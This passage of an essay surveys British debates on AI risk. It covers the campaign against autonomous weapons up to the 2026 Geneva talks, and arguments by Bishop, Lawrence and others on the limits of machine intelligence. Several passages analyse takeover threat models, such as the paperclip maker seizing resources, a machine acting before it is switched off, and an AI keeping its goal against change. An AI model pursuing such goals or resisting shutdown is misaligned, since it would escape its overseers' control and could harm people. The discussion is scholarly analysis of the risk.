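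Shanahan compares a chatbot's self to a mayfly because it exists only while the conversation is running. Bostrom's paperclip maker, by contrast, must hold the same goal for years. Shanahan thinks lasting memory and long periods of independent work may give models a more stable identity, and developers are adding both to make models more useful. If he is right, commercial pressure is pushing models towards the kind of machine Bostrom described.

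Shanahan has also returned to the question he left open in 2015, whether a machine could suffer. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), including Shanahan, Seth and Legg, sort theories of consciousness by what consciousness requires under each: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the living organism, or the organism in its environment. They then combine each theory's credibility with how well a given machine meets its conditions. If someone thinks it 60 per cent likely that the right computation is enough and 40 per cent likely that only a living body will do, that person should be about 60 per cent confident that a perfect computer copy of a brain is conscious. A language model, which computes very differently from a brain, would score lower. The method alone can't settle whether a machine is conscious, because the result depends on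 the weights, which experts dispute. In *Unconscious by default?*, written on 1 December, Fleming (2026) found scientists still declaring that AI is obviously not conscious or probably already is, and considered both claims dubious.

Shanahan once compared AI to a toaster and now sees it as something strange but mind-like, yet his advice to prepare early has changed much less. That advice never depended on a date, and it has been strengthened by recent progress, which was faster than his cautious view in 2018 suggested. His recent work is mainly about how to describe AI and whether it could be conscious, and it gives little indication of whether he now thinks a takeover is more likely.

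The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Puerto Rico conference, asked for research in 2015. A decade later it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. More than 134,000 people have signed it.

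## Noel Sharkey and the campaign against autonomous weapons

Noel Sharkey wanted international law to restrain AI long before the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, but he was worried about unintelligent machines. He was professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at Sheffield and a judge on the British television contest *Robot Wars*. In an August 2007 Guardian article, extracted in The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality* (2007), he warned that armies were going to give decisions about killing to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid".

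The US Army had just sent its first armed robots to Iraq. Soldiers still aimed and fired them by remote control, but Sharkey had read American plans for robots that would make those decisions themselves. The Pentagon proposed to spend about $4 billion on unmanned systems by 2010. In a February 2008 news story, preserved as CounterVortex's *Scientists want moratorium in "robot race"*, he said the plans left him "really scared". That winter, in *The grim reality of robots at war* (Sharkey, 2008), he called for international legislation on how, where and when armies could use autonomous robots.

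In September 2009 Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the German physicist Jürgen Altmann and two philosophers, Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow. In its founding statement, the committee asked governments to discuss prohibiting armed autonomous machines. In April 2013 ICRAC joined Human Rights Watch and other organisations in launching the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Governments then agreed to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The first meeting on the subject opened in Geneva in May 2014, less than a month after Hawking's first warning.

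### Fighters, civilians and proportion

Sharkey based his argument on the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbid attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military gain. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (Sharkey, 2009), he argued that robots could not make either judgment.

Scientific American reported in an article about his proposals that computers of the time could not reliably pick out a cow in a barnyard, let alone an enemy in the smoke of battle. Better cameras would have solved only part of the problem. The law defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, so programmers have no list of features for the weapon to detect. Fighters often wear no uniform, and the weapon must not attack those who are wounded or surrendering.

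To illustrate the difficulty, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. Their frightened mother runs towards them, shouting at them to stop. A human soldier can recognise her fear and the children's game, but a machine might register two armed people and a third one charging. It would have correctly detected the gun-like objects and the running woman, but misunderstood what everyone was doing. Human Rights Watch concluded that a robot could not grasp the intentions behind a person's actions.

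"Could not" was fair in 2012 but looks much too strong now. A leading AI model of 2026 would very probably describe a clear photograph of that scene as a mother and her children playing. A weapon has a harder task, because it may carry a small, cheap computer, see only a blurred shape from far above, and face an enemy trying to fool it. Still, the question now is how often a machine fails to tell fighters from civilians, and under what conditions.

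Proportionality has held up better as an objection. Sharkey divided it into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the munition and angle that will harm bystanders least, and software can help with that. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. If a sniper is firing from the roof of a block of flats, the commander must weigh the people inside against what killing the sniper would achieve. That depends on the rest of the battle, whether the sniper is about to leave anyway, and how the neighbourhood will react. There is no agreed way to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. Reasonable commanders may disagree, so nobody can test a machine by comparing its answers with the right ones.

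### Who answers for a mistake

Sharkey's remaining objection concerned blame. In an article for Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British campaign group, he listed those who might be responsible when a robot kills the wrong people: the manufacturer, the programmer, the designer, the defence department, the generals or admirals in charge, the operator and even the enemy, who might have fed the robot false signals. Because so many parties might be responsible, each can blame another.

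Joanna Bryson argued that a robot's makers and owners are always responsible for what it does. Governments could apply the same idea to weapons by making whoever launches one answerable for everything it does. That would close the legal gap, but it would sometimes mean punishing an officer for something nobody could have foreseen. Courts are reluctant to convict on those terms, so in practice the officer might well go free. The objection about responsibility is therefore weaker in principle than the other two, because legislators could remove it if they were willing.

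ICRAC went further than Sharkey's three objections, declaring that machines should not decide on the use of force and that at least one person must be responsible and legally accountable for every such decision. The principle was new, and ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* acknowledges that nobody claimed to derive it from any body of law, philosophy or science. Critics may find that unsatisfying, but a principle of this kind still applies when the machines improve, whereas an argument about cows in barnyards does not.

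### The frightened soldier

The best-known reply came from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who had worked for the US military. Arkin thought that robots, though imperfect, might eventually do less harm than soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or exhaustion. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is identified. Arkin could point to a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten American troops in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (Arkin, 2014), he argued that a robot might obey the laws of war as well as a human soldier without having a human's full moral faculties, though he accepted that this remained to be seen.

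The idea had supporters in the British armed forces. James Beldon, a Royal Air Force officer, won an essay prize in 2015 for *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a paper subtitled "Warfare's Best Humanitarian Hope?"

Sharkey first replied that Arkin was describing machines that did not exist. He proposed a global ban until autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war, which would put the burden of proof on their makers. This was a sensible answer, but Sharkey was conceding that the ban would end if the makers met that burden.

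By 2012 he wanted autonomous weapons banned outright. He made his case in a paper for the *International Review of the Red Cross*, and Alan Winfield was among the colleagues who commented on drafts. Sharkey (2012) blamed much of the confusion on the way military researchers described robots as if they were people. A robot that holds its fire is following a rule, not being humane, and it would follow a bad rule in the same way. It would also carry out any order to shoot a crowd, which frightened and angry soldiers have sometimes refused to do.

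Another problem with Arkin's comparison is that a remotely controlled robot can also wait, because it too has nobody inside whose life is at risk. The fair comparison is therefore with a remote operator who sits in safety and sees the same pictures. Such operators also kill civilians, and Sharkey complained that an "illusion of accuracy" had encouraged the use of drones in places full of civilians. In 2014 neither man had evidence on whether software would do better than these operators.

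He had another reason for disliking weapons that keep soldiers out of danger. *Killing Made Easy* (Sharkey, 2012) places robots at the end of a series of inventions, from thrown stones through bows and cannon to aerial bombing, that let people kill from further away. A government that can fight without losing its own soldiers may go to war more readily, and a perfectly accurate robot would make this worse.

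### What Sharkey thought of superintelligence

Sharkey does not seem to have published a direct answer to Hawking, so his position has to be inferred from interviews and from articles on other subjects. In the fullest source, a 2009 interview with New Scientist, he said that the intelligence in an AI system belonged to its designer, and that it was only an assumption that the mind works like a computer program. The mind, he said, might be physical and still be impossible for a computer to reproduce. He plainly thought that nobody had given him a reason to expect superintelligence, though he stopped short of calling it impossible.

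In a December 2012 Guardian column, excerpted in Robots and Avatars' *'America's mindless killer robots must be stopped' by Noel Sharkey* (2012), Sharkey wrote that the weapons he opposed had "not even a whiff of Skynet" about them. Skynet is the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Winfield disliked such films because they frightened the public about harmless robots, whereas Sharkey feared that generals would trust machines too much. He told Times Higher Education that the military had a strange view of AI drawn from science fiction.

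Sharkey's low opinion of machines was reasonable in 2009 but would be hard to defend now. The case for controlling weapons doesn't depend on it, as the argument of another of Hawking's British critics shows.

### Artificial stupidity and the $23 million book

Mark Bishop, professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths in London, belonged to ICRAC and had chaired the AISB, the AI society that reviewed the Principles of Robotics. Two weeks after Hawking's BBC interview, he told readers of New Scientist to fear artificial stupidity instead of artificial intelligence. His later chapter *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* argued that Hawking was essentially right about an existential danger from the widespread use of autonomous machines but wrong to worry about the singularity. Bishop also denied, on philosophical grounds, that computers could ever understand anything,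 but his point about weapons does not depend on those grounds.

His example came from Amazon. In April 2011 Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, found two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on developmental biology, on sale for about $1.7 million and $2.2 million. After watching the prices for several days, he worked out that the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, so as to be slightly cheaper, while the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not own a copy and planned to buy the cheaper one to fill any order.

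Each program made commercial sense alone, but together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.27, every time both took a turn. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds. The more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for postage, before somebody noticed and the cheaper copy's price fell to $106.23.

Neither program was intelligent, and their owners would not have found the problem by testing either one alone, because it came from the combination. If two hostile states put automatic defences along a border, each programmed to answer an attack with slightly more force than it received, a false alarm could set off the same kind of escalation. The book's price rose about once a day, but at one round a second, 52 rounds would take less than a minute. If either state had nuclear weapons, a chain of very stupid decisions could end in a catastrophe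 on the scale Hawking feared. Sharkey had also complained that countries were adopting these weapons without discussing how their many algorithms would interact.

A price cap would have stopped the Amazon sellers' programs, and an army can likewise put limits on its weapons. But an army can't test its system against the enemy's, because both sides keep their software secret. Stock exchanges suspend trading when automated trading becomes erratic, but no one has the authority to do the same to two armies. ICRAC was asking for the most obvious safeguard, a person on each side with enough time to judge whether an attack is real.

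### The open letter of July 2015

On 28 July 2015, at a conference in Buenos Aires, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Hawking signed it, as did Winfield and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. British researchers who had disagreed about superintelligence over the winter now supported the same request.

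This went further than the Principles of Robotics that Winfield had helped write five years earlier, which made an exception for national security. It was less of a change for Hawking, because his spring 2014 article had mentioned the efforts to ban such weapons.

The letter relied on a different argument from Sharkey's three objections. Its signatories said that autonomous weapons were feasible within years, not decades, and that a global arms race was virtually inevitable if any major power pressed ahead. They said that such weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, need no rare materials, so they would become cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Terrorists and dictators would use them for assassinations or for killing members of one ethnic group. Sharkey had warned of an arms race and of terrorist robots since 2007, but he had given at least as much weight to the machines' incompetence,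 whereas a drone sent to kill members of one ethnic group is more dangerous the better it can identify them.

This is why the two camps could agree. A rule that a person must control each attack is useful whether AI will always be stupid or will outwit humanity, so people who expect either can sign the letter. The letter also appealed to the researchers' self-interest, much as the Principles of Robotics had. It compared them to chemists who want nothing to do with chemical weapons, and warned that a public backlash could curtail the field's benefits.

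The wording left room for dispute. The word "offensive" excluded missile defences that already fired automatically at incoming rockets, but most weapons can both attack and defend. The phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 had introduced to the debate, did not specify how much control was enough.

Sharkey had gone some way towards answering that. He described five levels of control over an attack:

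| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplies information | Considers and chooses the target |
| 2 | Offers a list of targets | Chooses from the list |
| 3 | Chooses the target | Must approve before the attack |
| 4 | Chooses the target | Has a limited time to stop the attack |
| 5 | Chooses the target and attacks | Nothing |

Sharkey accepted the second level only if the person had enough time to consider the target. He rejected the third, although it requires a human to approve the attack, because people tend to approve what a machine suggests.

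### The British government's refusal

The British government had already opposed a ban in April 2015, as diplomats met again in Geneva. The Foreign Office told The Guardian that it saw no need for one because international humanitarian law was sufficient regulation. It added that Britain was not developing such weapons and that its armed forces would always keep weapons under human oversight and control.

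The legal point has some force. A weapon that failed Sharkey's first two tests would already be unlawful to use, and states that have accepted the relevant protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons for this kind of fault. (The campaign group Article 36 is named after the clause that requires the review.) But each state reviews its own weapons, usually in private. The Foreign Office's reply also did not answer the letter's main argument about an arms race, which a weapon can start even if it passes every legal test.

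Britain's promise not to build such weapons was weaker than it sounded. In 2011 the Ministry of Defence had defined an autonomous system as one able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no machine of the time came close to doing. A drone that picked out and attacked vehicles without human approval would not have met this definition, so Britain could have built one without breaking the promise.

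In 2022 the ministry adopted a more useful test, under which weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. This rules out Sharkey's fifth level and leaves the ministry to decide which of the other levels suits the context. The government still did not want a treaty.

On 5 September 2025, 42 states, including France and Germany, said that the draft rules under discussion in Geneva were ready for negotiation. Britain did not join them, as Article 36 complained in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. That November, an MP asked whether Britain supported treaty negotiations in 2027. The Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty did not give a plain yes or no, but said that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was the appropriate forum because it was inclusive, expert and based on consensus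 (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2025). Under consensus, any single member can block a decision, and Article 36 had predicted that Russia, the United States or others would probably do so.

### Geneva in November 2026

The 2015 letter correctly forecast that autonomous weapons were "years, not decades" away. In July 2026 a Russian drone operating with no human involvement killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from such a weapon (Cole and Wilkinson, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, 2026). Activists quoted in KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* say that armies have used such drones only in select instances so far. The International Committee of the Red Cross is more alarmed. Its position paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*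 (2026), calls them a reality that is spreading fast and warns that their users are unlikely to know who will be struck, or when and where.

Cole and Wilkinson also describe an American strike on a school in Iran. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, perhaps from out-of-date information, and the people checking it missed the error. Because humans were involved, this was not an autonomous weapon by the British definition. The case fits Sharkey's third level and illustrates why he rejects that level. According to press reports, the US military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. A hundred officers sharing that work would have six minutes for each decision, and ten would have 36 seconds.

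Diplomats met in Geneva from 16 November for the CCW's five-yearly review conference. The previous one, in 2021, had ended with a mandate that UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, called shockingly short of what was needed. This conference was better prepared. A group of government experts had agreed a report in September after three years' work, as its chair told the UN (2026), and the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots (2026), counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate. Nearly 100 states spoke in favour of a binding agreement during the conference, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

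The UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended without a treaty just before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's report, says that Russia led the objections and that Britain was among the countries that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. France and Germany took the same position, although they had called the draft rules ready for negotiation the year before. The members agreed on a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that they have two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional.

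The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. It goes further than the 2021 mandate, which set no specific goal. But Russia can block the result in 2028 as easily as it blocked the treaty in 2026.

Campaigners could also seek a treaty outside the CCW, as groups of willing states did for landmines and cluster munitions. Britain joined both treaties. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, says that negotiating such a treaty can take as little as 15 months. The objection is that the United States, Russia and China never joined those treaties, and a ban on autonomous weapons without them would leave out the countries most likely to build the weapons. Supporters reply that a treaty can make a weapon disreputable even among states that don't sign, though Russia has used cluster munitions heavily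 in Ukraine.

The British government has shown no interest in a weapons treaty. Asked in October 2026 how it was working with other countries to regulate military AI, it cited a UN resolution, a series of international meetings on responsible use, and work with NATO, but not a treaty (UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026)). Its defence investment plan sets aside more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030. In August the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine.

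## Mark Bishop and Neil Lawrence on the limits of machine intelligence

Mark Bishop answered Hawking with a warning about stupid weapons, but he also thought that some abilities of the human mind are beyond any computer and that the singularity could therefore never happen. Most of the British replies in December 2014 had amounted to "not yet", which further progress could make untrue. Bishop, and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence in 2016, described limits that they expected to remain however good the technology became.

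Bishop set out his case in an online essay in March 2015 and extended it in a later chapter on the singularity. In the chapter, he argues that computers lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight. He infers a permanent "humanity gap", meaning that a person working with an AI will always outdo the same AI working alone. This claim has already failed in chess, where a human partner now adds little to the best programs. Bishop had accepted that computers would keep improving at single tasks, and he based the wider claim on three philosophical arguments.

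### Searle's Chinese room

The argument about understanding comes from the American philosopher John Searle. Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, recounts that Yale's AI laboratory invited Searle to speak in the late 1970s. Researchers there had written programs that answered questions about very simple stories, and they said the programs understood the stories. A program given the story of Jack and Jill could explain that Jack went up the hill to fetch a pail of water.

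Searle imagined himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more Chinese characters. He looks up their shapes in the book and passes back the characters it specifies. Unknown to him, the characters he receives are questions about a story, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He still does not understand a word of Chinese. A computer running a program does what he is doing, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

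Critics at Berkeley gave what became the standard reply, that Searle is only one part of a system of man, rules and paper, and the whole system does understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, making him the whole system, and still understand no Chinese. Bishop adds that Searle might respond suitably to a joke told in Chinese but would not find it funny, whereas he would if it were told in English.

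That shows only that the man misses the joke, which the critics accept. They can reply that someone who had memorised the rules would have two systems in one head, and that questioning the English-speaking one reveals nothing about the other. Intuitions about a room like this are also hard to trust. If a program needs a trillion calculations to produce one word, a person doing one calculation a second would take almost 32,000 years to write it.

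Neither side has a test that would settle whether a machine can understand, but Hawking's warning does not depend on this, because Searle assumes that the answers are perfect. If the people outside worked for a bank and the characters he passed back were instructions to move money, the money would move whether or not anyone understood them.

### Dancing with Pixies

Bishop devised the argument about consciousness himself and called it "Dancing with Pixies". He used it to dispute the belief that running the right program is enough to give a machine feelings.

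The states of a program are labels that people attach to physical events. Alan Turing described a machine with a single arm that stopped at three positions on a clock face. He labelled the positions as three states of a program, but he could have assigned the labels differently. Suppose a robot feels pain while its program, given a fixed input, goes through the states A, B, A and C. Over the same period, a cup of tea cools from 80.0 degrees to 79.9, 79.8 and 79.7. If those temperatures are labelled A, B, A and C, the tea has gone through the same states as the robot. If going through those states produces pain, the tea was in pain too.

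The same trick works with any program and any object that keeps changing without repeating itself. If running a program produced consciousness, every cup, chair and rock would therefore contain countless feelings, the "pixies" of Bishop's argument. He thinks this is absurd and concludes that running a program cannot produce consciousness.

The usual reply, which the philosopher David Chalmers developed, is that the tea did not run the program, because a program also determines what would have happened with a different input. If someone had stroked the robot instead of hitting it, the robot would have gone into other states, but the tea would have cooled in the same way. Bishop answered that the unused parts of a program do nothing during any one run, so deleting them should not change what the robot feels.

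Unused possibilities often make a thing what it is. A lock that any key would open is a bad lock, even if nobody ever tries the wrong key. But it is odd to suppose that a robot's pain depends on what would have happened to the robot in other circumstances. Bishop's argument is therefore a real difficulty for anyone who thinks consciousness depends on the program alone, though less so for those who think it also depends on how a machine's parts physically affect each other.

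### Gödel's theorem and the proofs of 2026

Bishop relies on Roger Penrose for the claim about mathematical insight. Penrose based his argument on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system capable of elementary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argued that people can nevertheless see that such statements are true.

His version concerns computations that never stop. A program that searches for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will run for ever, and mathematicians can see why. Suppose that a single procedure, A, contained every method mathematicians have for establishing such things. Someone gives A the number of a computation, from a list of all computations that take one number as input, together with an input. A stops only if it has established that the computation will never stop. The argument then has four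 steps:

1. Apply A to computation *n* with the input *n*. This uses only one number, so it is itself a computation on the list. Call its position *k*.
2. Apply A to computation *k* with the input *k*. A is now examining its own run.
3. If A stopped, it would have established that this run never stops, which is a contradiction. So if A is reliable, the run goes on for ever.
4. We have just worked out that the run goes on for ever, but A can never report it.

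Mathematicians therefore know something that A cannot establish, although A was supposed to contain all their methods. Penrose concluded that human mathematical understanding is not a computation.

The third step is weak because its conclusion is conditional. A machine can also reason that the run never ends *if* A is reliable. To remove the condition, mathematicians would have to know that their methods, taken together, never lead to error. They have never written all those methods down, and they sometimes publish mistakes. Penrose thinks they would eventually find any error. But his conclusion, strictly stated, is that mathematicians are not using a procedure they could *know* to be sound, so they might still be using one that is merely very good. Bishop notes that Gödelian arguments have attracted fierce criticism, but that logicians do not all agree on where the fallacy lies.

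Since Bishop wrote, AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The same month OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about the fastest way to multiply large tables of numbers. Decades of human work had shown that the number of steps for two *n*-by-*n* tables need grow no faster than about *n* to the power 2.37. In October OpenAI had published a method that lowers the exponent to 2.25, which outside researchers have since re-proved, and the November paper shows that no method can do better. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

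These results do not contradict Gödel. The work on the exponent includes a formalisation in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean is a formal system, so there are truths that it cannot prove, but the problem mathematicians had struggled with was not one of them. The AI systems are also not the infallible procedure that Penrose considered. Like people, they make mistakes that somebody can find and correct. Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, reported that a sign error led to the withdrawal of the three AI-written mathematical papers.

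If the machines found their proofs without insight, then solving some of the hardest problems in mathematics does not take insight. A machine that lacks it might therefore still be able to design a better machine, which is all Hawking needed for his argument.

### Whether danger requires a mind

Bishop applied his three arguments to safety. He wrote that without understanding, consciousness or insight, a robot's apparent purposes only reflect its designer's, so it would have no reason to subjugate humanity unless an engineer had programmed it to.

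Margaret Boden, who helped draft the Principles of Robotics, made a similar case to the British Academy Review in 2018. She did not think robots would take over, because they would not be intelligent enough and would not want to. "They don't want anything, they do what they are designed to do," she said. But she added that, in solving the problems people set them, they might find solutions "which don't suit us".

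Bostrom was worried about exactly that. His paperclip maker gets its goal from people and pursues it in a way they never foresaw. Bishop's own Amazon example counts against him, since neither seller's program wanted anything and nobody had told either to ask $23 million for a book about flies. A far more capable program could do far more damage in the same way. Lawrence drew the same conclusion a year after his review of Bostrom. In the abstract of *Living Together* (2017), a paper on mind and machine, he wrote that people should fear *non-sentient* intelligence, not the sentient kind.

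Bishop's 2021 paper also collects blunders that no person would make. Researchers altered the surface of a 3D-printed toy turtle so that an image classifier took it for a rifle from every viewpoint they tried. Apple's assistant Siri mishandled a request to add a litre of books to a shopping list. These failures are good evidence about those systems, but they do not strengthen the Chinese room argument, because Searle assumed flawless answers and argued that even those would not prove that a machine understands.

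Bishop's more practical claims have fared badly. He argued that classical neural networks suit only data whose relationships work like distances and that most things in the world are not like that, asking what the natural ordering of "banana" and "door" is. But language models convert words into long lists of numbers, in effect positions in a space, and can discuss both things well. Bishop also wrote that there had been almost no progress in getting machines to apply knowledge from one field to another, whereas a leading model of 2026 can translate a contract, write a program and prove a theorem. He quoted a Google engineer, François Chollet, who had said in 2017 that if AI were going to improve itself it would already be doing so. AI now does much of the work of building its successors, though people still direct it.

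Luciano Floridi's objections have aged similarly. Bishop had borrowed a comparison from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in which a monkey that climbs a tree gets a little nearer to the moon but will never reach it. Floridi (2016) used the same image in the Financial Times article *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, describing existing technology as the top of the tree. As evidence he gave a question from the 2015 edition of an annual Turing test contest: if a car could not fit in a parking space because it was too small, what was too small? One prize-winning program answered that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. The leading models of 2026 answer the question easily, so there was at least much more room for progress than Floridi thought.

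Floridi's argument about robots was stronger. He said machines succeed because people rebuild the world to suit them, as car makers do when they build a factory around industrial robots. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he divided people in the debate into a Church of Singularitarians and a Church of AItheists and said both were mistaken. But his own view that true AI is "utterly implausible" is hard to distinguish from that of the AItheists, who would surely include Bishop.

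Bishop proposes that meaning depends on having a living body and a place in society, so putting a program in a robot would not be enough. He and his colleague Slawomir Nasuto argued that even a robot controlled by living brain cells in a dish would not understand what it was doing, because the experimenter, rather than the cells' needs, determines how the robot is connected to the world. Lawrence also thought that the difference between people and machines had to do with bodies, but he tried to measure that difference.

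### Lawrence's embodiment factor

Lawrence was professor of machine learning at Sheffield when he reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog in May 2016. He complained that Bostrom had ignored how differently people and computers communicate. A person's brain does an enormous amount of computing, but the person can share very little of it by speaking or writing. Lawrence called the ratio of computing to communicating the embodiment factor.

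That month Lawrence gave rough figures in a public talk, *What Kind of AI have we Created?* (Lawrence, 2016). The last two rows of this table follow from those figures, if each calculation counts as one bit of information.

| | Person | Desktop computer |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second | 1,000 trillion | 10 billion |
| Bits communicated per second | 100 | 1 billion |
| Embodiment factor | 10 trillion | 10 |
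| Time to pass on one second's computing | About 317,000 years | 10 seconds |

The estimates are very loose. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (Lawrence, 2022) gives times of 5 billion years and 20 minutes, while Lawrence's *Mind and Machine Intelligence* gives 15 billion years and a couple of minutes. Much depends on the assumed number of calculations the brain performs, which nobody knows, but the gap is so large on any of these figures that Lawrence's basic point holds. He compared all of us to Jean-Dominique Bauby, the French journalist who dictated a memoir by blinking after a stroke had paralysed him. The comparison would also work with Hawking, who chose his letters by moving his cheek.

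Lawrence believed that this bottleneck had shaped human intelligence. People cannot read one another's thoughts, so they have to guess what others know, feel and intend, and he suspected that they became intelligent by getting better at guessing. Computers can simply send one another their data. If the bottleneck produced emotional intelligence, a machine might not be able to acquire it without the same handicap. Improving one ability might also make another worse. A machine that outperformed people in every respect, which is how Lawrence understood superintelligence, might therefore be impossible.

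Language models are evidence against the first part of this. They can respond tactfully to a person in distress because they learned from text by people who had the bottleneck, without having it themselves. The second part may be true but offer little protection, because a machine could be worse than people at some things and still be far better at science, persuasion and war. The embodiment factor is even a reason for alarm, because a thousand copies of a program can share what each has learned almost at once, while a surgeon takes years to train another surgeon.

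### The limits of prediction

Lawrence's strongest argument was that no intelligence could predict very far into the future. Any model of the world simplifies it, and in a complicated system the errors grow as the forecast reaches further ahead. If a forecast starts with an error of 1 per cent that doubles at every step, the error is 64 per cent after six steps and passes 100 per cent during the seventh, when the forecast becomes useless. Data ten times better would cut the initial error to 0.1 per cent but extend the forecast by only about three steps, and data a thousand times better would extend it by only ten.

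Lawrence therefore expected a "singularity" in intelligence to run into diminishing returns and level off, as precision engineering has. Engineers long ago built machine tools that could make parts more precisely than any human hand, and used them to make better tools. Nobody found this frightening, and physics limits how precise the tools can become.

This is a better argument than Winfield's claim that each improvement is harder than the last, because it gives a reason for the difficulty. But Lawrence conceded that improvement would probably level off far above human ability. On this point he questioned only whether the result would be as unimaginable as Bostrom suggested.

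A machine can also beat a person with much less than perfect foresight. In the example, people with the 1 per cent error can see six steps ahead and a machine with the better data can see nine. Neither can see the twentieth, but a general or an investor who can reliably see three steps further than every rival will usually win. Bostrom's defenders made a similar point in a dispute with another of his critics, the American computer scientist Ernest Davis. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published by MIRI, an American institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, points out that Bostrom never said intelligence could be infinite or make a machine omnipotent.

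### One final goal

Lawrence applied the same reasoning to the paperclip maker. Bostrom had supposed that a machine told to make a million paperclips could never be certain it had succeeded, so it would keep using resources to make sure. Lawrence thought this was the behaviour of a "savant idiot", because an intelligent agent unsure what its actions would achieve would wait for more information and save its energy.

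That is often good advice, but it depends on how much is lost by waiting. Lawrence himself noted that an agent with limited time must eventually act. A machine that expected people to switch it off tomorrow would have a reason to act today. If it cared only about paperclips, it would be willing to use the world's energy for a tiny improvement in its chances of success.

Lawrence also objected that no superintelligence would have a single, simple final goal. People have many goals, which often conflict, and they weigh them by values that change as the world does. He thought this flexibility was part of intelligence, so a machine without it would do worse than people in at least one important way and would not be superintelligent.

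This argument settles only what to call the machine and leaves open what it could do. Having several goals doesn't make an agent safe either, since people have many goals and still wage war. Lawrence was right, however, that engineers would not build advanced AI by typing in one final goal. The leading models of 2026 acquire their behaviour from enormous amounts of text and many kinds of further training, and nobody can state their goals in a sentence. Bostrom's example now looks dated, but the models are no easier to control as a result.

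Lawrence complained that Bostrom never defined intelligence, and defined it himself as the use of information to make decisions that save energy. Two readers, including Rob Bensinger, who had written MIRI's reply to Davis, pointed out that this was sloppy, because an agent could apparently excel by doing nothing. Lawrence agreed and added that the energy must be saved in pursuit of "a given task". But if intelligence is measured against a given task, a machine can be very intelligent in pursuing a foolish or harmful one, as Bostrom had argued with his paperclip example.

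The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom wrote the book, invited Lawrence to give a seminar and discuss his criticisms. Lawrence later added a link to the recording to his review.

In his 2019 lecture, Yorick Wilks, a British researcher on language and computers, asked why a superintelligence would keep a fixed goal when it could override its programming, and when people change their own aims as circumstances change. The usual answer is that a machine would judge any change by the goal it already had. If it wants paperclips now, it can foresee that wanting something else would lead to fewer of them. Wilks also wondered why a superintelligence would be hostile, since people have generally worshipped their supposed creators. But believers usually think their creator is wiser than they are, and a superintelligence would know that its makers were not. Wilks did not conclude that AI was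 harmless, and he thought it could make existing dangers, such as weapons, cheaper and more deadly.

### From Bostrom's book to *The Atomic Human*

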